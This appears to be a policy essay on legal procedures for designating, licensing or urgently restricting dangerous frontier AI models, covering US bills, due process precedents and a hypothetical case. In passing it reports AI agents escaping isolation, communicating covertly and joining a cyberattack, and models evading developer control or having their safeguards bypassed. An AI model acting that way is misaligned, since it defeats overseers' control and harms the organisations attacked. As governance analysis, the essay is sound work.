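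This also affects how an agency should treat a trial like the one with the hundred novices. Statistical significance is a convention for deciding when scientists may announce a finding, and it does not reflect the consequences of being wrong. A result that falls short of significance can still raise the probability above 10 per cent.

A serious objection is that an official can justify any designation by making *M* large enough. If a missed designation might cost $1 trillion and a false one $500 million, the line falls to 0.05 per cent. In the example above, one of the 82 models the test clears is dangerous, so a cleared model has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above the line, so the agency would have to designate every model whatever the test showed. A legislature that believes those figures should impose the duty on all providers by a general rule and not pretend to judge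 models one at a time.

Courts would not currently enforce this formula. Under substantial-evidence review, courts do not examine how sure the agency was. European judges review the facts more strictly but would probably still defer to the agency on how much danger a test result implies. If the statute does not specify how sure the agency must be, officials could apply a 10 per cent standard to one provider and a 50 per cent standard to the next. A judge would struggle to notice, because officials could cite the same test in both decisions.

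## American proposals to restrict dangerous models, 2025 to 2026

The US government has already restricted two frontier models without a statute written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received an export-control directive suspending the use of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the order was so complicated that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Cato called the evaluation behind the order, which concerned an alleged safety flaw in Fable, obscure and debatable. The Institute for Law & AI saw the episode as a reason for Congress to legislate, because the export controls gave the company no due process.

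Members of Congress have since offered several replacements, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw a whole class of dangerous models.

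California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already regulate frontier models without designating any. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and put heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Revenue matters under the state laws only for this "large" category, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer works out its own status from its accounts and training records, then publishes a safety plan and reports serious incidents. Because no official names a particular model, a developer that objects to the threshold has to complain to the legislature, as in *Bi-Metallic*.

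### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in July, contains a detailed emergency procedure. Trahan revised the bill in November. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, because the model:

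- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition partly settles what a model should be compared with. Information does not count if people can find it in similar form somewhere other than in a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose model), so a provider cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model answers the same question. The provider might still argue that help from a free model is "publicly available".

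The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. A model that criminals might misuse within the next five years could qualify. A judge might hesitate to read an emergency power that broadly, so Congress should specify whether the disaster itself must be close.

A worse problem is that the regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, new models with the same dangerous abilities will fall below the threshold, and the Secretary could not use this power to restrict them.

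### Who decides, and on what finding

The Secretary makes the final decision alone, whereas the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) needs a two-thirds vote to designate a company. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the Act's regulations, but can overrule that official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions.

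A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods for making one, and section 8 does not require it to publish any. After *MetLife*, an agency that publishes its methods can expect to lose in court if it departs from them. A cautious Secretary may therefore prefer not to publish any, and providers would not know how the department would judge their models.

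The evidence would often come from a licensed private evaluator. Any company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it unredacted records. The evaluator would report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Officials could see the unredacted report and supporting material on request. This would largely solve the problem METR had at Anthropic, where the company decided which evidence outsiders could read.

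The bill sets a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for restricting a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm. If a model escapes its test environment, the provider may have to report the escape within 72 hours, but the Secretary can't restrict the model unless the escape points to a catastrophe of the size the bill describes.

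### Forty-five days without a court

The Secretary may issue a provisional order before making the full finding, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the provider notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to do so. This resembles the urgency exception in *NCRI*, except that nobody outside the executive branch can reject the explanation at that stage.

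Take a provisional order served without warning on 1 March 2027:

- The provider has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide.
- The order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless a final order replaces it sooner.
- A final order issued on 14 April lapses on 13 July, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

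A provider that asks on 2 March is entitled to a decision by 1 April, and the provisional order then lapses within a week. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, or a final order unless a provisional one is in force. If the Secretary delays, the provider is therefore released from the order, whereas the PMOI stayed on the terrorist list for almost two years while the Secretary of State reconsidered.

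At the hearing the Secretary must disclose "all information" behind the order, with no exception for secrets, whereas *NCRI* and *Hesai* require disclosure of only the unclassified evidence. The Secretary must also show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill doesn't define that term, but federal procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, and there it means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. The bill doesn't specify whether the provider may question witnesses or whether the hearing officer, whom the Secretary may appoint, must be independent. It also doesn't address what an order would cost the provider and its customers, so a provider might argue, as MetLife did successfully, that the government had to consider those costs.

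No court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except to hear a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A provider that says the Secretary misread a test, or is punishing it for its opinions, would apparently have to wait for a final order. In the San Francisco case, by contrast, Anthropic had an injunction seventeen days after it sued. If the provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the text seems to rule out ordinary review altogether, although American judges usually require very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred courts from hearing a constitutional claim.

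The federal trial court in Washington would hear every challenge to a final order, and appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, so a provider would not have to litigate in two cities. The court would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order, and the judge could suspend it only after finding it unlawful. By contrast, WuXi had to show only that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

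### How an order ends, and what it reaches

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the risk. The provider can apply for release at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider designated on the Commission's initiative must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. Each order is limited to 90 days, and the government must show that the danger still exists each time it renews the order, even if the provider has not applied for release.

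Because providers replace their models quickly, the bill extends an order to modified versions and to later models that learn substantially from the restricted model's outputs, unless the order says otherwise. A provider could not avoid the order by changing the version number. But the order would also cover a smaller, safer model trained on those outputs, even if nobody had tested it. The order binds the provider, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

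Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one in June would be unenforceable if that was its reason, but officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The Pentagon, for example, complained that Anthropic's Claude might fail during an operation, which is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

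### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. He had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). According to Transformer, his bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is a licensing requirement, which differs from a designation mainly in that a model whose danger is uncertain stays unreleased until it is approved.

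Suppose tests leave a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The model stays on sale if an agency can designate only models above 50 per cent, but stays off the market if the agency can approve only models below 5 per cent. The legislature's choice of procedure therefore decides the outcome for any model whose chance of being dangerous is between 5 and 50 per cent. Since no test can rule out an ability, a provider that has to prove safety depends on how much testing the agency considers enough.

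Delay in designating a model leaves the public exposed, while delay in licensing one reduces the already short time the provider has to sell it. The licensing agency has less reason to hurry, because it will be blamed far more for approving a model that kills people than for delaying a useful one. Slow licensing is a serious drawback, but a licence requires the check to happen before anyone can copy the weights, which no designation can do.

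It also weakens the provider's due process claim. A company loses something it already had when the government takes its product off the market, but a licence applicant normally has a protected interest only if the law entitles it to approval once it meets set conditions. If a statute provides that the agency "shall" approve a model that passes certain tests, a refused provider can demand reasons and a hearing. If the agency "may" approve the model, the provider might have to rely on the statute's own procedure and on arbitrary-and-capricious review.

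Some proposals would require testing but not approval. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluator in that plan could not block a model, and that the company could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Such a test protects the public only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time and a separate power to act on the results.

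The SAFE AI Act combines several of these methods. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. Transformer reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

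| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who acts | If the danger is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk, above 10^26 operations | Secretary of Commerce | The model stays available unless there is adequate evidence |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The model waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger", for the emergency power | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Depends on the final wording |
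| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capabilities in the statute's definition | Congress, through the ban itself | Advanced development pauses until a regulator has rules |

Proposals also differ on which department should hold an emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would give it to Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

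### A ban by definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to their summary, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a review process in place.

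A ban of this kind needs no designation, since a company breaks the law by building the system whether or not an official has named it. The company still has to know what it may not build. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI, and the argument has some merit under the first definition. Models that prove famous conjectures and finish a day's programming by themselves already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the definition sets no measurable threshold for "a broad range". A criminal court could find the wording too vague to enforce. The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets it.

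The sponsors could reply that a licence or an emergency order comes too late for a system that can outwit its inspectors. If so, arguments about hearings are irrelevant. It would still help if an official ruled in advance on whether a planned system falls under the ban. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

### Speech, and the fear of misuse

Blocking a model may also restrict speech, and American courts are most suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that any ban imposed before a court rules must be brief. If judges treated a model like a film, a licensing law that made the provider prove safety would fail that test, and 45 days without access to a judge quite possibly would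 too.

The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. That reasoning fits a model that breaks into networks fairly well, but it fits less well when the danger comes from what the model explains in words, or when a researcher wants to publish weights for others to study.

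These powers raise civil-liberties objections even if a model is not considered speech. A Commerce Secretary answers to the President, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how a dispute with one company can turn into a finding about its product. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for written reasons, deadlines and disclosure would make it harder to fabricate such a finding, but its delay in access to court would also make a fabricated finding harder to stop.

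### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, and in October Politico published a confidential draft that the company had given to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

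In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The comparison with present law is a little unfair, because almost any procedure is harder to use than a directive with no hearing. The criticism that the draft's list of harms is too narrow is easier to defend, because the list omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

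The following month Dario Amodei proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could apply to all companies, but somebody would have to decide whether a particular model was "much stronger", and its provider would want a hearing on that.

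David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping the rules for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts legislation in private, and a leading provider can afford evaluators that a newcomer cannot. But a waiting period would burden the companies with the strongest models most, and a law can exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act exempts them from its twice-yearly assessments. Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends on thresholds and exemptions that Congress would have to write.

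## A designation procedure for frontier models, step by step

Scholars designing controls for frontier models have mostly written about licensing, which puts the check before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that licences might become justified if the risks grew severe enough. It considered requiring a licence for development as well as release, because someone could steal or leak a model before it went on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases such a scheme on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. The regulator would authorise each large training run, and during the run it and the company would agree on what the finished model must show and which experiments would show it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval procedure would give an aggrieved developer enough legal protection even if the First Amendment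 covers language models.

Suppose a new American statute lets an agency designate a model as systemically dangerous if it can take over well-defended computer networks with little human help. The provider must then pay for outside security audits and protect the model's weights against theft. If the public version has poor safeguards, the agency may also limit the model's hacking abilities to customers the provider has vetted. Marlow, an invented company, is about to release Marlow 5.

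### Before the agency names anyone

On 11 January 2027, after public comment, the agency publishes the kinds of test it will use, how it will weigh safeguards, and how probable the danger must be before it designates a model. FSOC lost to MetLife partly because it departed from its own guidance, so the agency should commit only to what it intends to do. The statute should require this guidance, because otherwise a cautious official would be safer publishing none. Developers can train for a published test, much as some banks shrink their balance sheets each December. The agency can limit this by publishing the type of test and the passing score while keeping the test networks secret and rebuilding them often.

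The agency then tests models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crossing this threshold has no other consequence. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of such thresholds as one of the main difficulties with its own scheme. The agency should therefore be able to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and to test a model below it if the agency gives written reasons.

Marlow 5 took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Marlow notifies the agency on 1 March and hands over two versions of the model, the one it will sell and one without safeguards. It doesn't have to argue anything yet, unlike a provider under the EU's AI Act, which may have to rebut a presumption before it has a finished model. In a step borrowed from *Certified Safe*, the agency and Marlow agree in advance on the versions, tools and time allowed for the tests. If they can't agree, the agency decides and records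 Marlow's objection.

Marlow releases the model on 15 March while two laboratories are still testing it on different networks. In the first laboratory, the version without safeguards takes over the network in 9 runs out of 10. The public version does so in 4 out of 10 when the testers use a known trick to get past its safeguards. The second laboratory tests only the version without safeguards, which succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. On 29 March the agency's investigators provisionally find that Marlow 5 belongs in the class.

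### Six weeks from notice to decision

| Date in 2027 | Step | Earlier experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Prior notice, with the unclassified record | WuXi could have corrected the Pentagon's misread percentage in a short letter |
| 1 April | Cleared lawyers and experts see the rest of the file | The Ninth Circuit held that OFAC should have considered this for Al Haramain |
| 14 April | Marlow finishes rerunning the tests | A setup error gave OpenAI's models extra access in a British test |
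| 19 April | Marlow's written reply | The PMOI could submit its own evidence but not answer the government's |
| 26 April | Hearing before officials who did not investigate | The Pentagon's negotiator also wrote the case against Anthropic |
| 10 May | Decision with reasons | FSOC never estimated the damage MetLife could do, or the cost of designating it |
| 24 May | Last day to go to court | The AI Act may leave a provider with no decision to challenge |
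| 9 July | Court's deadline to rule | Zalando waited more than two years |
| 10 November | Designation lapses unless the agency renews it | Names stayed on the UN list long after the reasons had expired |

The notice has to connect each test result to a danger named in the statute. If the investigators later find a new ground for designation, Marlow gets fourteen days to answer it. This rule is meant to prevent what happened to ByteDance, which first learned of one of the European Commission's claims from the decision.

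The file includes hazardous details of two unfixed software flaws that Marlow 5 found during the tests, and publishing them would help attackers. These details are easier to handle than the secrets in the terrorist cases, because the agency has to keep them from the public but can usually show them to Marlow's engineers, whose model found the flaws. The agency may need to keep other material from Marlow too, such as the design of the hidden test network or intelligence about a criminal group. Marlow's cleared lawyer and an outside expert can read that material, and Marlow gets a summary.

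Security clearances can take months, so the agency should keep a list of lawyers and experts who already have them and let the provider choose from it. Those chosen still can't discuss the secret part of the case with the people who know the model best. If the case depends critically on something that only officials may see, the agency should leave out that ground or get the same evidence another way, which it can often do by running another test on the model.

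Marlow must also give the agency its internal test results under seal. If it refuses, the agency may assume that the results would have hurt Marlow's case. Without this rule, a provider could do what Anthropic did with METR's evidence and then complain that the agency had too little evidence.

The right to rerun the tests is the only step without a close precedent in the earlier regimes. A bank's collapse or a meeting with Osama bin Laden's associates can't be repeated, but Marlow can put the same model into the same network again and check the result. Median runs in the British test took between 15 and 43 hours, so two weeks is enough for a cyber test if several runs happen at once. Two weeks is far too short for a trial with hundreds of novices, so the provider would have to rely on the raw data unless the agency extended the deadline.

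Marlow must register its reruns in advance and report all of them. A model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so a provider that could choose which runs to report would nearly always have a failure to report.

On 9 April Marlow blocks the trick that got past the safeguards, and the public version then fails all ten runs. This favours Marlow but is not conclusive, because a true success rate of up to 26 per cent could still produce ten failures in a row. The investigators ask for thirty more runs, which also all fail, and the upper limit drops to 7 per cent.

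The hearing takes a day, and Marlow's expert questions the people who designed the tests. A panel of three officials, one of them a computer scientist, decides the case. The panel members took no part in the investigation and may not discuss the case privately with the investigators. Their reasons must address who might misuse the model and how plausible that is, how much damage those people could do, how much of it a designation would prevent, and what a designation would cost Marlow and its customers.

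On 10 May the panel designates Marlow 5 because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. It orders the audits and the protection against theft, but it doesn't restrict sales, because the fix works. If the agency had skipped the notice and acted on 29 March, it would have restricted sales over a weakness that Marlow repaired in eleven days.

### The court, and the way out

Marlow has fourteen days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which must rule within sixty days of the decision. The judges should defer to the panel on what a test result implies, but they should check that the reports contain what the panel says they do. This review is less thorough than the one European judges gave Kadi and somewhat more thorough than American courts usually give. Marlow can ask for a suspension in the meantime if it shows that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later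 win could not repair.

If the court finds a mistake, it sends the designation back to the agency, and the designation lapses unless the agency corrects the mistake within thirty days. The PMOI stayed listed for more than two years after it won in court in 2010, whereas MetLife's designation ended the day it won. A fixed period protects the public while the agency redoes its work and gives the agency a reason to hurry.

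The designation lapses after six months unless the agency tests the model again and renews it. Marlow can also apply to have the designation lifted whenever it changes the model, and the agency must answer within fourteen days, as in the FRONTIER Act. A short-staffed agency might miss a deadline and let a dangerous model lose its designation. The legislature could allow one extension of thirty days, but if it allows many, reassessment will become a formality.

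### Emergency orders in aviation

Six weeks is too long if somebody is about to do something irreversible. The FAA has faced this problem for decades, because a pilot who isn't fit to fly may have a flight tomorrow. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, it can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot, a mechanic or an airline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an emergency order can also apply to an aircraft's type certificate, which covers a whole design.

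Normally the FAA has to hear the holder first, and an appeal suspends the order. In an emergency it may skip the hearing, though it still has to give its reasons, and the order takes effect at once. The holder can then turn to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency best known for investigating crashes. For a holder who uses all of the time allowed, the deadlines run as follows:

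- Day 2: the holder petitions the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The petition also counts as an appeal against the order itself.
- Day 4: the FAA replies.
- Day 7: a judge at the NTSB rules on the emergency, without a hearing.
- Day 32: the judge holds a full hearing, which typically takes one or two days, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and announces a decision at the end of it.
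- Day 62: the full board disposes of any further appeal.

The holder can waive the fast timetable to get more time to prepare. At the full hearing, the NTSB is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids either side from discussing the merits privately with the people deciding the case.

Congress added the seven-day check in 2000, after the FAA took away the medical certificate of Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. None of the 24 petitions filed under it in the first six months succeeded, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. The judge threw out six for procedural reasons and rejected the other 18 because he had to assume that all the FAA's allegations were true. When one pilot lost his certificate over flights he had made 17 months earlier, the judge said that "emergency" can describe something serious even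 if it is not urgent.

Another case concerned an aircraft dispatcher named Baird, whose school had kept incomplete records of her training. When she heard that the FAA was checking them, she sent it certified proof of her hours. The FAA did not reply for five months, then issued an emergency order suspending her certificate. The judge called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. Asked when he might ever suspend such an order, he said it would be hard to think of a case.

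The rule is now a little better. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, the judge still assumes the allegations are true but may consider evidence about whether immediate action was appropriate. Since 2012, pilots have also been able to ask a federal trial court for "independent and expedited review" of the decision to make an order effective at once, according to NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

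The FAA's record is better than these stories suggest. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 3,742 cases from 1990 to 1997 that began with an emergency order. More than three quarters ended in a suspension or revocation, and the FAA dropped fewer than 5 per cent because there was no violation or not enough proof. GAO's earlier *Aviation Safety* (1991) covers 52 emergency revocations of small carriers, five of which ended in a reversal or a lesser penalty. These figures don't give a true error rate, because a case counts as a success for the FAA even when the certificate holder couldn't afford to fight it.

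They do show how the use of an emergency power can grow. In 1990 the FAA decided that revocations for lack of qualification should generally take effect at once, and emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. In half of the emergency cases, the FAA had known of the violation for more than about four months before it acted. In *Acting unethically?*, a column for a pilots' association, Hassing accuses the FAA of declaring emergencies to get around a rule against complaints more than six months old.

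The FAA can fairly defend its delay in some of these cases. In February 2026 it revoked a charter company's certificate over false training records from 2019 to 2024 (FAA (2026)). Forged records take a long time to find, and a pilot who never passed the test is still just as dangerous when the FAA finds out. But this doesn't justify waiting months after the agency knows the facts.

### An emergency order for a model

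Suppose that on Wednesday 7 April, halfway through the ordinary procedure, Marlow announces that it will publish the weights of Marlow 5 the following Monday. The agency may order it to wait, without a hearing, if it sets out in the order:

- what it expects to happen, and roughly when;
- the evidence that this model would make it possible;
- why the harm would come before the ordinary decision on 10 May, and could not be undone;
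- why a narrower order would not be enough.

Publication meets this test fairly easily. If Marlow had only sold access through its own servers, the agency would need a new development, such as criminals starting to use a method that gets around the safeguards.

The agency serves the order on Thursday 8 April. Marlow has until 10 April to petition an independent judge, the agency replies by 12 April, and the judge rules by 15 April. The order lapses on 29 April. The agency can renew it once, for another 21 days, if it shows that the danger still exists. A renewal would keep the order in force until the decision on 10 May.

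| | Aviation | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Marlow's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to ask for review | 2 days | 10 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Who reviews | Judge at a separate agency | The Secretary who issued the order | The Secretary who issued the order | Independent judge |
| Time to rule | 5 days | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Does the order expire? | No | After 45 days | No | After 21 days |

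The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) copies the aviation deadlines almost exactly but omits the separate agency, so a provider would be asking the same official to reconsider. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines, proposes that emergency orders include written reasons, expire after a short time, be renewed only on a fresh showing, and be reviewed promptly. He adds that an order should specify the conditions for restarting and who certifies that the provider has met them.

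The judge in Marlow's case should not have to assume that the agency's facts are true. In five days, a judge can read two laboratory reports, including the secret parts, and assess whether they would probably support a designation, even though there isn't time to retry the tests. If the agency has known the facts for more than a few weeks, it should have to explain the delay.

The export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 would have failed at the first item on the list. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and the government gave its evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. This is the company's own account. A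 judge given a week with both models could have checked it, and might equally have found that the bypass was worse than Anthropic thought. Fable came back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. That fix was probably the best part of the episode, and a statute could require every order to specify the fix that would end it.

An order should also restrict the model no more than necessary, because hospitals or power companies may be using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials start by slowing a model down or cutting off some users, and would make the provider preserve the weights and usage data (Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*). Preserving them also matters to the provider, which can't rerun a test on a version that no longer exists.

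The last safeguard is a ban on reissuing an expired order on the same facts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order.

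### Copies and successors

By summer Marlow will have changed the model several times. If the designation covered only the exact weights the laboratories tested, Marlow could escape it with an afternoon of extra training. But a designation covering everything connected with Marlow 5 would include models that nobody has tested and that may be harmless.

A workable rule is to presume that a version made by further training of the same weights has the same abilities, and to let the provider rebut this by running the same test. Forty runs of a cyber test would cost less than $7,000 at the British median of $168 a run. The presumption fits less well for a small model that learned from Marlow 5's answers, because it may have learned to write emails but nothing about networks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover such a model without a test, but a quick screening test first would be fairer.

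In 2021, as Perez recounts, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with face data collected without proper consent. Covering every such model was reasonable because the wrong lay in how the company got the data, which further training can't change. A dangerous ability, however, may or may not survive further training.

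A new model, trained from scratch, needs a new designation. The agency can rely on earlier court rulings about its criteria and test methods, and it should have to follow the rulings that went against it. If the agency designates Marlow 6 on the same grounds while the case about Marlow 5 is still pending, Marlow should be able to add the new designation to the existing lawsuit. Otherwise Marlow would be in the same position as Hesai, which lost in the trial court in 2025 and won its appeal in August 2026, two months after the Pentagon had listed it again.

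Further training can also make a model dangerous. If a customer trains a harmless model on hacking manuals until it meets the criteria, the customer becomes the provider of that version and receives the notice. But if almost anyone could do this in a weekend, the weakness belongs to the original model, and the agency should test for it by attempting such training itself.

### Weights that are already public

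Now suppose the judge lifts the emergency order on 15 April and Marlow publishes the weights the next day. The panel can still designate the model in May, but the affected parties now include websites that host the files, cloud companies that run them, and small firms that have built products on them. The agency doesn't know most of their names.

It can notify Marlow and the large hosts directly and everyone else by publication, then hear them together. Aviation law offers a usable test for who may appeal, since it lets anyone "substantially affected" by an NTSB order go to court. A host that must delete the files would qualify, and so would a firm whose product stops working. Someone who downloaded the model out of curiosity might not. The test shouldn't be much stricter, because by then the developer may no longer be interested in appealing. For example, users rather than developers brought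 the case that took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list.

A designation can still have only a limited effect. Hosts can remove exact copies of the model, as a 2025 American law already requires platforms to try to do with intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Software can easily recognise an exact copy, but a little further training changes the file enough that it no longer matches. Perez would let emergency orders apply to cloud companies and model-hosting services, which he says no current law does. Those orders would not affect a determined criminal who runs the model on his own hardware.

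This changes how sure the agency should be before it designates a model. In the earlier example, a false designation cost $500 million and a missed one $4.5 billion, so the agency should have designated the model if the probability that it was dangerous was above 10 per cent. If copies are so widespread that designation would prevent only a fifth of the harm, a missed designation costs $900 million and the threshold rises to 36 per cent. The test report may be the most useful part of a late designation, because software companies can use it to fix the flaws the model can exploit.

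### Can the hearing finish in time?

Suppose Marlow 5 is the company's main product for eight months, until Marlow 6 replaces it in mid-November 2027. Under this procedure, the agency decides eight weeks after Marlow 5's release, and the court rules by 9 July, a little before the midpoint of those eight months. ByteDance's case against the European Commission took eight months even on an expedited timetable. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on 24 May would end in January 2028, two months after Marlow 6 replaced Marlow 5.

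A hearing can therefore finish in time only if the legislature binds the court as well as the agency. A provider that ships a new model every eight weeks is a harder case. No court could keep up with that pace, so the procedure would have to rely mostly on the presumption about further training.

A model that is obsolete for customers can still be dangerous, because attackers don't need the newest one. The danger falls as people fix the flaws the model can exploit, and the timing of those fixes has little to do with when the provider stops advertising it.

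### Too slow, or too hasty?

One objection to this procedure is that it is too slow for events like those of July 2026. According to Perez, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An agency that had to write a notice first would not have helped.

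An agency that could act without a hearing would not have acted in time either, because no official knew what was happening. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need ways to shut down a dangerous system rapidly, and notes that this is relatively straightforward while the system stays inside data centres. Perez would require whoever controls the servers to keep the means of stopping a model ready. These are good ideas, and a hearing six weeks before a designation doesn't interfere with them.

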